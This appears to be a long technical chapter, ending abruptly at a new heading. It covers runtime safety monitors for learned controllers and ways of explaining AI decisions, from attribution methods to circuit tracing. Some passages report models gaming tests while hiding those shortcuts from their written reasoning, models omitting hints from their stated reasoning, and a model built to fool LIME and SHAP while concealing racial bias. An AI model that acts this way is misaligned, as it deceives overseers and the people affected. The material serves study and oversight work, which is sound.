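In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the F-16 fighter fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the pilot did not respond to automatic voice warnings or two radio calls from an instructor. As the instructor called a third time, a system called Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Engineers call this kind of automatic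 intervention runtime assurance, and it works the same way when the main controller is a neural network instead of a pilot.

### An untrusted controller and a simple fallback

The Simplex architecture, a widely used form of runtime assurance, has three parts. A high-performance controller that engineers do not fully trust normally runs the system, a simpler controller serves as a fallback, and a monitor decides which of them has control. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the fallback only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, so it does not need to do the main controller's job. For example, Auto GCAS can pull an F-16 out of a dive without being able to fly a mission.

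This reduces what engineers have to prove. Proofs about large networks are mostly infeasible, but a switching rule and a fixed manoeuvre may be simple enough to check thoroughly. Hobbs and colleagues add that this check does not get harder as the main controller grows, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change that controller. Both points matter to a company that updates its driving software every few weeks. But Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job, because the extra parts add cost and can fail too.

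Some fallbacks are also too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks while the system runs, and proves that the resulting architecture is safe. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

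Aviation already has a standard for such designs, F3269-21, which the standards organisation ASTM (2021) wrote for the approval of uncrewed aircraft. Its examples include a machine-learning autopilot. NASA has also tested the approach on small drones. Ancel (2024) describes flights in which a monitor ran independently of the autopilot, and either the monitor or the pilot could start an emergency manoeuvre.

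### The last moment to switch

A monitor has to switch to the fallback before a limit is broken, while the fallback can still prevent a crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not crashed yet, but braking can no longer stop it in time.

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/2a. At 30 metres a second, braking at 6 metres per second squared, that is 75 metres. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, takes 0.05 seconds to decide and hand over, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act, the car can travel up to 10.5 metres more before it starts to slow. The monitor therefore has to switch to braking at least 85.5 metres from a stationary obstacle. If it switches at 80 metres, the car can hit the obstacle at about 8 metres a second. On a wet road that halves the braking rate, the car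 needs up to 160.5 metres, so a monitor set for dry roads would switch far too late.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a system with much tighter timing. A neural network with 769 weights balanced a rod upright on a motor-driven arm. The monitor calculated an instability index from the angles of the arm and rod and their rates of change. The index was 0 when the rod was balanced, and the fallback controller could still recover the rod while the index was below 1. When a strong push made the network lose control, the monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the rod.

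The monitor returned control to the network only when the index fell below 0.1. With a single threshold, control could have switched back and forth many times a second. Phan, Grosu and colleagues point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that the fallback in the original Simplex design kept control permanently.

Nesti and colleagues ran their monitor every 2 milliseconds and their controller every 4. In 10,000 measurements, the network's slowest response took 3.976 milliseconds, just inside the 4-millisecond limit. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 responses with none late rule out only late-response rates above 3 in 10,000. At 250 commands a second, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean a late command about every 13 seconds. The monitor therefore also checks that the network's output is fresh, and can switch if it isn't.

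A single bad command could still, in principle, push the rod beyond recovery before the monitor's next check, so a full guarantee requires the monitor to predict the next state instead of reading the present one. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because computing time was limited, their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

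### What a monitor can watch

Limits on physical quantities, such as speed or distance from an obstacle, are the most directly connected to harm. Nesti and colleagues also built a rover that drove along a corridor, and its monitor used safety zones based on distances measured by a laser scanner. Such a monitor depends on accurate sensor data, so if it takes its distances from the same camera and network that failed to detect a pedestrian, it will miss the pedestrian too.

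A monitor can also look for unfamiliar inputs. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) cites SelfOracle, which uses a network trained to compress and reconstruct images. The network reconstructs images less accurately when they differ from its training data, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. But an unfamiliar or misread scene is not always dangerous. In the paper's example, a car mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck and still keeps a safe distance. A familiar scene can also be dangerous, as when Waymo's cars stopped for school buses and then drove on.

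Monitoring the main network's own uncertainty takes little extra computing, since a classifier already gives each answer a probability, but it can give a wrong answer a high probability. A system can also run several networks and raise an alarm when they disagree, which takes more computing and works only if they make different mistakes. If each of three networks misses a pedestrian in one frame in 1,000, and the misses are independent, all three miss the same pedestrian in one frame in a billion. If half of each network's misses come from the same gap in their shared training data, all three miss the pedestrian in about one frame in 2,000.

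In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note that correct answers are often unavailable while a system runs, so engineers watch for changes in its inputs and outputs instead. Such changes don't show whether the system has become less accurate. If a hospital opens a ward for heart patients, for example, its alarm will receive different readings but may be just as accurate as before.

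### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction, which some verification tools use for statistical guarantees, can also turn a record of past errors into a margin with a stated probability. Suppose a car's network predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. Engineers can set the margin as follows:

- They record the prediction error, in metres, in each of n separate test runs.
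- They choose an acceptable chance α that the margin will be too small.
- They sort the errors and take the k-th smallest as the margin q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 runs and α = 0.05, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.8 metres, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the planned path comes within 0.8 metres of the pedestrian's predicted position. The guarantee is

P(new error ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

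The new error has a 95% chance of being within the margin because it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and 95 of them are within the margin.

The 95 percent is an average over all conditions. If a tenth of the predictions are made at night, the margin could be large enough for 99 percent of daytime predictions but only 59 percent of nighttime ones. It is also an average over possible sets of test runs. About one set of 99 runs in 40 would produce a margin that is large enough for fewer than 90 percent of predictions. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a stricter guarantee, which limits the chance of drawing such a set to a chosen value δ.

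The argument fails if the new error comes from different conditions. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, visibility and social norms as conditions that may change. If errors follow an exponential distribution and become 50 percent larger on average in dense traffic, a margin set to cover 95 percent of the earlier errors will cover only 86 percent of the new ones.

In a closed loop, using the margin can change the conditions it was based on. Engineers may record the errors while the car drives without a margin, then add one. As *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) explains, other road users react to the more cautious car, so the recorded errors no longer represent those it will meet. For example, a pedestrian who sees a wider gap may step out sooner. Recording new errors gives a new margin, which changes the car's behaviour again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments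 via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem.

One repair is to change the controller in steps, and at each step widen the margin by the most that the change could increase the errors. If the margin is 0.8 metres and the change could add at most 0.3, the next margin is 1.1. This requires a known limit on how strongly others will react, which is hard to establish for human drivers.

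*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes some alternatives with weaker guarantees. One method eventually settles on a stable margin, under certain conditions, but does not guarantee that each margin along the way is large enough. Another adjusts the margin continuously and guarantees only that it will be large enough a set percentage of the time over the long run. A car could meet a 95 percent target over an hour even if its margin was too small for three consecutive minutes.

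### The arithmetic of false alarms

A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 1 percent of checks in safe conditions raise an alarm, an hour of safe operation produces 360 false alarms. Reducing that to one an hour would require a false-alarm rate below 0.003 percent.

Engineers can make the monitor act on fewer false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row before it acts. The table assumes that false alarms are independent, that the car travels at 30 metres a second, and that each check detects a real danger 90 percent of the time.

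| Alarms required in a row | False activations | Added delay | Extra distance | Chance of acting at the first opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 an hour | None | None | 90% |
| 2 | 3.6 an hour | 0.1 seconds | 3 metres | 81% |
| 3 | One in 28 hours | 0.2 seconds | 6 metres | 73% |
| 5 | One in 32 years | 0.4 seconds | 12 metres | 59% |

False alarms are rarely independent, so requiring three in a row prevents fewer false activations than it would if they were. If low sun disrupts the monitor for two seconds, the monitor raises 20 false alarms in a row. The 360 false alarms an hour might come from 18 such episodes, and requiring three in a row would then leave 18 false activations an hour. Even with independent alarms, a car that meets a real emergency once in 100 hours would have between three and four false activations for each real one.

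How much harm a false activation does depends on the system. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single unnecessary pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Its designers therefore ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, which gives Auto GCAS a 1.5-second window in which to act.

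### NASA's runway centreline tracker

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) applies several of these ideas to an uncrewed aircraft taxiing down a runway. A neural network uses images from a wing camera to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A simple controller steers using these two estimates. The researchers tested the system in a flight simulator, in runs of about three minutes.

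Their monitor reads its signals once a second and checks 28 requirements. The table gives examples.

| What the monitor watches | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|
| Position | The aircraft is not right of the centreline and pointing further right for more than 10 seconds |
| Steering | The aircraft neither weaves slowly nor vibrates |
| Network output | The estimates neither stay frozen nor jump about |
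| Surroundings | The local time is between 9:00 and 14:30 |
| Camera | Nothing blocks a critical part of the image for long |
| Switching | Control does not pass back and forth too often |

The time limit of 2:30 p.m. came from the tests. The network was trained only on images taken at 9 a.m. It performed best around noon and worse earlier in the day, when the images were darker. Its success rate dropped after 2 p.m., and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's own shadow on the runway had effectively stopped it from working. The limit therefore still includes the first half hour of this decline.

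The monitor chooses between two networks. One performs better overall but fails when dirt covers certain parts of the lens. The other is less accurate but less sensitive to dirt, so the monitor switches to that network when it detects dirt in one of those places. If neither network meets the requirements, the monitor switches to a conventional fallback.

He and Schumann don't report how many failures the monitor caught or how many false alarms it raised, so their results are better evidence for the choice of rules than for the monitor's reliability. The delays in the rules also matter, because an aircraft moving at 5 metres a second and pointing 5 degrees off course moves 4.4 metres sideways in the ten seconds that the position rule allows.

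The position rule also relies on the network's own estimate. In many of Sharifi and colleagues' simulations of a similar tracker, the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real centreline. A network making this mistake would produce normal-looking estimates that placed the aircraft close to the centreline. The monitor described by He and Schumann compares the estimate with the navigation system's position when tracking begins, so it might miss the mistake if it happened later.

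### Forecasting a violation

Sharifi and colleagues tried to predict violations. Their monitor receives the tracker's recent outputs, the aircraft's actual distance from the centreline and conditions such as cloud cover. It forecasts that distance over the next three seconds and raises an alarm if the forecast exceeds 5 metres. The monitor doesn't need the tracker's weights or training data, which suits companies that buy such components.

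The forecast is a range of probabilities, so engineers can choose how cautious the monitor should be. The monitor raises an alarm when a violation is more likely than not if they use the median forecast, or when the estimated chance is as low as half a percent if they use the 99.5th percentile.

The researchers compared four forecasting networks (Seq2Seq, DeepAR, MQCNN and TFT) on 1,996 simulated taxi runs and a much smaller set of simulated drives. TFT, which uses the transformer design common in language models, was the most accurate overall at three seconds. The table shows its results.

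| Limit | Forecast used | Violations caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft within 5 metres of the centreline | Median | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| | 99.5th percentile | Nearly 100% | 92.4% |
| Aircraft heading within 5 degrees | Median | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| | 99.5th percentile | 93.2% | 30.8% |
| Car within 5 metres of the lane's centreline | Median | 62.7% | 88.0% |
| | 99.5th percentile | 98.5% | 60.5% |

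The centreline results look excellent partly because violations were common, appearing in the test portion of 52 percent of the taxi runs. Heading violations appeared in 22 percent, and more than two thirds of the heading alarms were false with the cautious setting. Violations should be far rarer in real operation, so an even larger share of the alarms would probably be false.

TFT took about 2 milliseconds per forecast, within the 10 to 16 milliseconds that the researchers cite for comparable control and vision systems. It needed at most 700 megabytes of memory, 17.5 percent of what a small onboard graphics processor has. However, the researchers ran their experiments on a data-centre processor, and a small onboard one would probably be slower. Forecasting 12 seconds ahead gave more time to react but was less accurate. DeepAR did best at that range, but it forecasts one step at a time and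 took 10 milliseconds or more in some settings.

### Handing over to a person

Sharifi and colleagues chose three seconds because they take it as the minimum time a person needs to take control of a vehicle at 30 miles an hour. At 30 metres a second, a driver who needed three seconds would travel 165 metres before stopping, 90 of them before braking. The automatic fallback in the earlier example needed 85.5 metres. Because three seconds is a minimum, a monitor that gives exactly that much warning helps only the quickest drivers.

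Staying attentive also becomes harder as the system improves. If a car needs help once in 100 hours, someone who supervises it for 40 hours a week has one emergency every two and a half weeks, but has to be ready for it at any second. In the extreme case of the F-16, the pilot could not respond to the warnings, and Auto GCAS acted by itself. A car can also warn the driver first and, if the driver doesn't respond, brake while there is still room.

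Remote staff are slower still, since they have to receive the images and understand the scene. They are better suited to answering questions when the car is stationary and can wait, and even then they can be wrong, as they were in Austin. Many cars may also need help at once, as they did during San Francisco's power cut. If 200 cars stop together and ten assistants spend two minutes on each, the last car waits 40 minutes.

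Stopping can be dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a safe circling path as the fallback for an aeroplane, which can't stop in the air, and a safe orbit for a spacecraft. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. Pulling over is safer, but the car has to find a free space at the roadside, which may require the same kind of learned vision that the monitor has just flagged as unreliable. A software agent halted halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable, so its fallback has to undo earlier commands as well as stop new ones.

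### When nobody can define the unsafe state

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) notes that the Simplex design requires engineers to separate safe states clearly from unsafe ones. They can do this for a dive towards the ground or a car approaching a wall, but it is much harder when harm depends on rules or context. A monitor that watched only for collisions would have raised no alarm when Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, because Waymo reported no collisions. Engineers could write a rule against this after the incidents, but a monitor can enforce only the rules they have already thought to write.

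Harmful actions are hardest to recognize when the system is a software agent. Deleting a folder may be the right way to free space on a server, or it may destroy the only copy of a company's records. A monitor can block the deletion of named folders, but no list covers every harmful action. Watching for unusual commands would miss harmful commands that are routine, and would also flag some correct repairs. Companies can still reduce the damage, even from actions nobody foresaw, by limiting what an agent is allowed to change and keeping backups that it can't reach.

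## Explaining a decision after the fact

When a monitor fails to prevent a harmful action, as will sometimes happen, people want to know why the system took it. Suppose a driverless taxi brakes hard on an empty road and a passenger hits her head. An engineer wants to know the cause so that the company can fix it. The operator, who has 200 more taxis running the same software, wants to know whether to trust them for the rest of the afternoon. The passenger wants a reason she can contest. If the company tells her that the car detected a pedestrian at 2:03 p.m., she can use the video to show that the road was empty, but she has nothing to dispute if it tells her only that a network's output passed a threshold.

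Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a similar split in what people want from an explanation. A developer may want to know every input a model uses, to drop the rest. A doctor wants to know whether the model relies on something with no biological relevance, and a regulator wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects its decisions. They argue that no existing method answers all three questions.

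### Recording enough to replay a decision

All of these people are better off if engineers can run the decision again. For the taxi, that takes a record of:

- the sensor data, map and route that the software received
- the exact version of the software, its weights and its settings
- the outputs that passed between its components, such as detected objects, predicted movements and the paths it considered
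- the time at which each input arrived and each output left
- any random numbers it used and any messages from remote staff.

Engineers can use the intermediate outputs to locate the fault. If the list of detected objects has a pedestrian where the video shows a shadow, the fault is in the vision component. If the list is correct, the planner is a more likely cause. The timing matters because if a frame arrived 150 milliseconds late, the car may have used an older one to make its decision. A replay without that delay would give the software the newer frame, and the car might not brake.

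Eight cameras that each record ten 2-megabyte frames a second produce 576 gigabytes an hour. A company might therefore keep only the most recent 30 seconds (4.8 gigabytes) and save them permanently after a collision or hard braking. Those triggers would not have caught a Waymo car that drove gently past a stopped school bus. A permanent log of detected objects and chosen paths, at 10 kilobytes per decision, takes only 0.36 gigabytes an hour, and engineers can search it later for events that nobody thought to use as triggers.

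The replay first has to reproduce the original output, allowing for small rounding differences between processors. Engineers can then change one thing at a time, for instance by editing out the shadow or running the previous release on the same data. Comparing releases works well for faults like the school-bus one, which Waymo traced to a software change. A software agent is harder to replay, since its language model often runs on another company's computers. If that company withdraws the model, no one can run the decision again, even with a complete transcript.

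### Dividing the credit among the inputs

An engineer with a replay still has to choose what to change among thousands of inputs. Feature attribution methods help by giving each input, or feature, a score for its contribution to one output. Many use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. As *Compensated Integrated Gradients for Reliable Explanation of Electroencephalogram Signal Classification* explains, it was designed to divide a team's gains fairly, by averaging how much the team would lose without a given player over all combinations of the others. For a model with n features, the score of feature i is

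φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known.

Take the old hospital alarm, which outputs 1 (an alert) if heart rate is above 130 and oxygen saturation is below 90 percent, and 0 otherwise. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a heart rate that high, 20 percent have saturation that low, and the two are independent. For a patient at 135 and 88, the values of v are:

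| What is known | Average output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 |
| Heart rate | 0.20 |
| Oxygen | 0.10 |
| Both | 1 |

With two features, the weight in the formula is always ½:

Heart rate: ½ × (0.20 − 0.02) + ½ × (1 − 0.10) = 0.54

Oxygen: ½ × (0.10 − 0.02) + ½ × (1 − 0.20) = 0.44

The scores add up to 0.98, the difference between the rule's output for this patient and its average output. The rule requires both conditions, but heart rate scores higher because a high heart rate is rarer. On a heart ward where 40 percent of patients have a high heart rate, the same patient's scores would be 0.36 for heart rate and 0.56 for oxygen. Oxygen would then score higher, although neither the rule nor the patient has changed, so anyone who presents such scores should also say which patients were used for comparison.

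Analysts must also decide how to average over the unknown features. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* describes two common choices. One averages over patients who share the known values, and the other draws the unknown values from all patients. If half the patients with a high heart rate also had low oxygen, the first choice would give scores of 0.60 and 0.35, and the second 0.525 and 0.425. Computing the scores can also take a long time, because 30 features can be combined into about a billion sets. SHAP, a popular tool, therefore estimates the scores from a sample.

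LIME, another popular tool, fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour near one input. It makes altered copies x′ of the input, runs the black box f on them, and finds the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here π(x′) gives more weight to closer copies, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the number of features g uses. The coefficients of g are the explanation, and they depend on how much the copies differ from the original input. If every copy stays within one unit of 135 and 88, all of them trigger an alert, and LIME gives both features a coefficient of zero. Outsiders can use LIME and the usual version of SHAP without seeing a model's weights.

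### Tests of the explanation methods

For image networks, engineers often display the scores as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network had learned, so a map that explains how it recognised a bird, for example, should change. Maps made from plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, did change, but those made with Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM did not.

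The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, much as it would for a properly trained network. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained network. An engineer could mistake such a map of a bird photo for a good explanation because it outlines the bird.

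*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the randomisation test depends on the images. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided BackProp highlighted that object, and its map looked different from a random network's. In a picture with one object, there is little else to highlight, so the two maps can look alike. A tester should therefore repeat the test on their own network, using scenes that contain several objects.

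A dishonest developer can also build a model that deceives the tools. The altered copies often look unlike any real case, so Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, trained a detector to tell the two apart. They then built a model that gave biased answers to real cases and harmless ones to altered copies. One such model used records of 6,172 defendants from Florida and rated people as high risk purely because they were African American. The researchers report that neither LIME nor SHAP identified race as important.

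Ordinary testing on real records would have exposed this model, because it would have rated nearly all the African American defendants high risk and nearly everyone else low. Anyone who has real cases should compare a model's outputs for different groups before relying on an explanation tool.

Attribution can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. Suppose another patient has a heart rate of 135 and saturation of 95, so the old alarm does not sound. With the original figures, heart rate scores +0.09 and oxygen −0.11. No heart rate would trigger an alert at that oxygen level, yet the positive score might suggest that a faster one would bring the patient closer to an alert.

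*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. The theorem covers methods whose scores add up to the difference between the output and an average output, and whose score for each feature depends only on that feature's own effect when the model simply adds up separate effects. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, two models can have identical scores and behave quite differently near the input. Someone who sees only the scores therefore can't be sure of predicting better than chance whether raising a feature would raise the output.

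The theorem covers only the worst case, so the researchers also tested the methods on typical networks, training ten on each of eight standard data sets. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular data sets, but no method did well on images. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features one by one can fail even for simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that scoring features in groups avoids this failure.

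Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. To find out whether a feature affects the output, a tester can vary it at random n times. The chance of detecting a real effect is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is how far the feature may move, ε is the smallest change in output that counts, and L limits how steeply the output can change. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five runs give a 92 percent chance. For ten features that may act together, the number rises to about 20,000. At 42 milliseconds a run, the median for the retrained openpilot model, that takes 14 minutes. An engineer investigating an injury can wait that long, but an operator deciding whether to stop a car can't.

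### Where attribution has helped

The best evidence for attribution concerns shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason. Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for Model Science*, describe models that seemed excellent at detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays but often relied on hospital-specific features, such as medical devices. They suggest that saliency maps might have revealed this. Researchers can check such claims by planting a shortcut, confirming that the model uses it, and seeing whether the attribution method finds it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends this kind of test because the right answer is known.

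*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) applies it to models that read images and text together. A planted line of text naming the site raised the share of the decision attributed to text from 41 to 73 percent. At one setting, the method detected 81 percent of text shortcuts, and it wrongly flagged 6.7 percent of ordinary predictions on a set of chest X-rays. At those rates, if one prediction in 100 relied on a shortcut, 10,000 predictions would produce 81 correct flags and about 660 false ones. An engineer choosing cases to inspect could accept that many false flags, but a doctor deciding whether to trust one diagnosis could not.

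Other recent methods use more than one image. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, link a prediction to specific regions of specific training images. Their method found planted patches that ordinary attribution missed. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, rank the regions of each image by importance and combine the rankings over a whole data set. They compare the model under test with one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as sex. The method can reveal patterns that nobody would notice in one X-ray. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), attribution helped researchers debug models of gene activity, but their biological conclusions depended on suitable baselines and controls.

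*Feature salience* (2026) argues that attribution tends to follow visually prominent features whether or not they are informative, which casts doubt on the inference behind many success stories. In a well-known case, a saliency map for a horse classifier highlighted a photographer's watermark, which did turn out to be a shortcut. If the argument is right, the map might also have highlighted a watermark that was not a shortcut. A highlighted feature is therefore something to test, for example by removing the watermark and running the model again.

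Haufe and colleagues add that a feature can improve a model's predictions even if it doesn't predict the answer by itself. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure, and so does age, but the disease is equally common at every age. A good model subtracts the effect of age from the blood pressure reading, so attribution gives age a high score. A developer could correctly conclude from that score that the model needs the patient's age, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude that older patients are more at risk.

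Explanations don't reliably help the people who receive them either. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) calls the evidence from user studies mixed, and cites several studies where explanations made people rely more on a system whether or not it was right. The taxi operator would learn more from how often the software has braked unnecessarily in similar light.

### Explanations with a proof

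A verified explanation gives a guarantee instead of scores. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines a set of features as sufficient if fixing them at their current values keeps the classification the same, however the other features change. In practice, the guarantee covers only changes up to a chosen size. The set is minimal if removing any one feature would break the guarantee. A program can look for such a set by freeing one feature at a time and using a neural network verifier to check whether the classification can then change.

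*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma and Urban, 2026) gives the example of a small tumour classifier with nine features, each of which may change by up to 0.6. The verifier proves that the first five can vary together without affecting the result. When the sixth also varies, it finds a combination that changes the classification, so the sixth is added to the explanation. It runs out of time on the seventh, proves that the eighth can vary, and runs out of time again on the ninth. The explanation is therefore the sixth, seventh and ninth features. The proof guarantees that changes to the other six can't alter the result while these three stay fixed. It doesn't show that the seventh and ninth matter, because the verifier ran out of time on both.

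On large networks, timeouts can fill the explanation with unresolved features. De Palma and Urban's alternative keeps these features separate and lets them vary in later steps, which makes it easier to find changes that alter the result. The table gives their results on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. The tests on the two larger networks use the new definition and allow bigger changes, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

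| ReLUs in the network | Largest change per pixel | Pixels in the explanation | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| About 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| About 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

For the largest network, explanations cover an average of 58 percent of the image, and more than half of those pixels are unresolved. The averages for that network come from only three images. Under the older definition, each explanation took about four hours and contained no pixel that the verifier had shown to matter. At 74 minutes a frame, explaining 20 seconds of driving at ten frames a second would take about ten days, even if a driving network were this small.

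The order in which the program frees the pixels also affects the result. On the largest network, four different orders gave explanations that averaged between 429 and 552 pixels. Two experts could therefore present a court with different explanations of the same decision, each backed by a proof.

### Tracing circuits inside the model

Attribution and verified explanations link inputs to outputs, and researchers who trace circuits try to find the steps in between. They record a network's internal activity, look for patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, then suppress or replace a pattern to see whether the output changes as expected. Biecek and colleagues compare this with neuroscience, where damage to one part of the brain can reveal what that part does.

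In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity representing Texas, which led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. This change is evidence that the Texas pattern helped cause the original answer, whereas highlighting a word in the question could not support a causal claim.

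The same researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then it captured only part of the computation, and a person needed hours to interpret the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Some findings do stay useful for newer models. Biecek and colleagues say that induction heads, components that help a model continue a repeated pattern, were found in the small model GPT-2 and are still relevant to understanding GPT-4. But nobody can yet use circuits to explain completely why an agent chose a particular command.

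### Reasons that the model writes itself

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some driving models do something similar. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 (2025), for example, writes a short reason before it plans a path. Such text is very easy to record, and anyone can read it. An injured passenger could dispute a sentence such as "slowing for a pedestrian on the right".

However, the text may not describe what produced the action. When the Anthropic researchers asked their model how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one. But in the circuits they traced, one path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. In another Anthropic study from 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time, and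 DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

Developers can check whether a driving model's written reason matches its path, and can train the model to make the two agree. But the reason and the path can match even when the reason is wrong. The stated reason might be a pedestrian, for example, when the car is slowing because of the brake lights ahead. To tell the two causes apart, a tester has to remove the pedestrian from a simulated copy of the scene and see whether the car still slows.

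Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways to earn a high grade without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. One such shortcut is writing code that passes the tests but does nothing else. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

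If those signs track the real number of shortcuts, the total rose from 100 at the start to 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. The number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have seen a 61 percent improvement while the problem was getting worse. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

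### Models that people can read from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. An explanation can't match a black box perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the black box. If a simple explanation matches the model in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 percent, and the person affected can't tell which group their case is in.

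Rudin also rejects the idea that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful data. She gives the example of three rules that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, using only age, sex and the number of previous offences. The rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data. A defendant can check the three facts they use and challenge an error. The pneumonia team's decision not to use a neural network they couldn't read also supports her case.

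Haufe and colleagues reply that a simple model can also be misread. Anyone can see the age coefficient in a linear model that corrects blood pressure for age, but a reader who doesn't know how age, blood pressure and the disease are related may draw the same wrong conclusion from it as from an attribution score. This is a fair objection to claims that such models explain the disease. The objection is weaker when the reader wants to know what the model will do, because they can work out its output for any patient.

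Readable models can also grow too complex to follow, but *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) identifies models that add up the effects of small groups of features as a useful middle ground. If the groups are few and overlap little, a program can find the smallest provably sufficient explanation in reasonable time. For general networks, finding such an explanation is harder than verification.

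The strongest practical objection is that a readable model may perform worse. If a neural network catches 95 percent of collapses and a readable alarm catches 90, a hospital that chose the readable one would miss five more of every hundred collapses. Rudin's argument is a reason for developers to build both and measure the difference, which may be close to zero.

For camera images, the difference in accuracy is usually large, since nobody has written readable rules that recognise pedestrians as well as a neural network does. Developers can still put readable rules after the network, so that the car brakes whenever the network classifies something in the car's path as a pedestrian. The injured passenger would then get a true reason for the braking and could contest it, but the engineer would still have to find out why the network mistook a shadow for a person.

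## Auditing a system from outside

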